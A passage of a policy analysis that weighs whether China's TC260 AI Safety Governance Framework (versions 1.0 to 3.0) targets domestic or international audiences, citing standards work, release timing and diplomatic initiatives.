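Their best evidence is that TC260 quickly drew up a list of standards to implement version 1.0. They also point out that TC260 published 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity campaign, one week before the UN General Assembly. At the UN meetings, China presented a different proposal, the AI+ International Cooperation Initiative, which encouraged other countries to spread AI through their economies. SESEC similarly reads 2.0 as part of an effort to build a comprehensive system of AI safety governance in China. Geopolitechs expects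 the CAC to concentrate on domestic rules while a new international organisation represents China abroad.

There is also substantial evidence that the framework addresses a foreign audience, including its official English texts and its link to the Global AI Governance Initiative. TC260 introduced 1.0 as a way to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. A CNCERT/CC official said that 2.0 would advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, and Lin's article on it in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily had a headline about "global collaboration". Jiang quotes Hong Yanqing's view that the framework's measures on labelling AI content follow American and European approaches and offer a "China solution" to the world.

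Foreign experts have noticed version 2.0. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses it together with guidance from Southeast Asian governments and a research agenda that scientists from several countries wrote in Singapore. This shows that version 2.0 has international influence, but not that its drafters wrote it mainly to gain that influence.

On balance, the domestic reading of 2.0 is more convincing. Writing standards takes companies and officials years of work, far more than translating a document. The detailed advice on logs, software components and rollback is also unlikely to have been written to impress diplomats.

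Version 3.0 puts more emphasis on international cooperation. In it, TC260 repeats Xi's call for countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and endorses the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the German broadcaster DW, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed the agreement to establish that organisation in July 2026. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, sees developing countries as the main audience for China's proposals at that time. The emphasis on cooperation supports an existing government policy, so it doesn't necessarily mean that TC260 now writes mainly for foreigners.

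TC260 would probably have published 3.0 on the same day even without a summit in Washington. All three versions came out on a Monday in mid-September, during the annual cybersecurity week. Still, the date could also look diplomatic. Lim reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised an essay on AI safety by Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, on the day of the release. Ten days later Xi was in Washington, where he urged AI safeguards while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

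China's position in those weeks helps clarify its priorities. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter article from an American think tank, Lee (2026) notes that Beijing dismissed American proposals to slow AI development as "fearmongering" in the same month that Xi called for human control. The two statements are compatible. A country can add stop buttons, tests and monitoring while its companies develop AI as fast as they can, but a slowdown would mean giving up some of the growth that the AI+ plan is supposed to bring.
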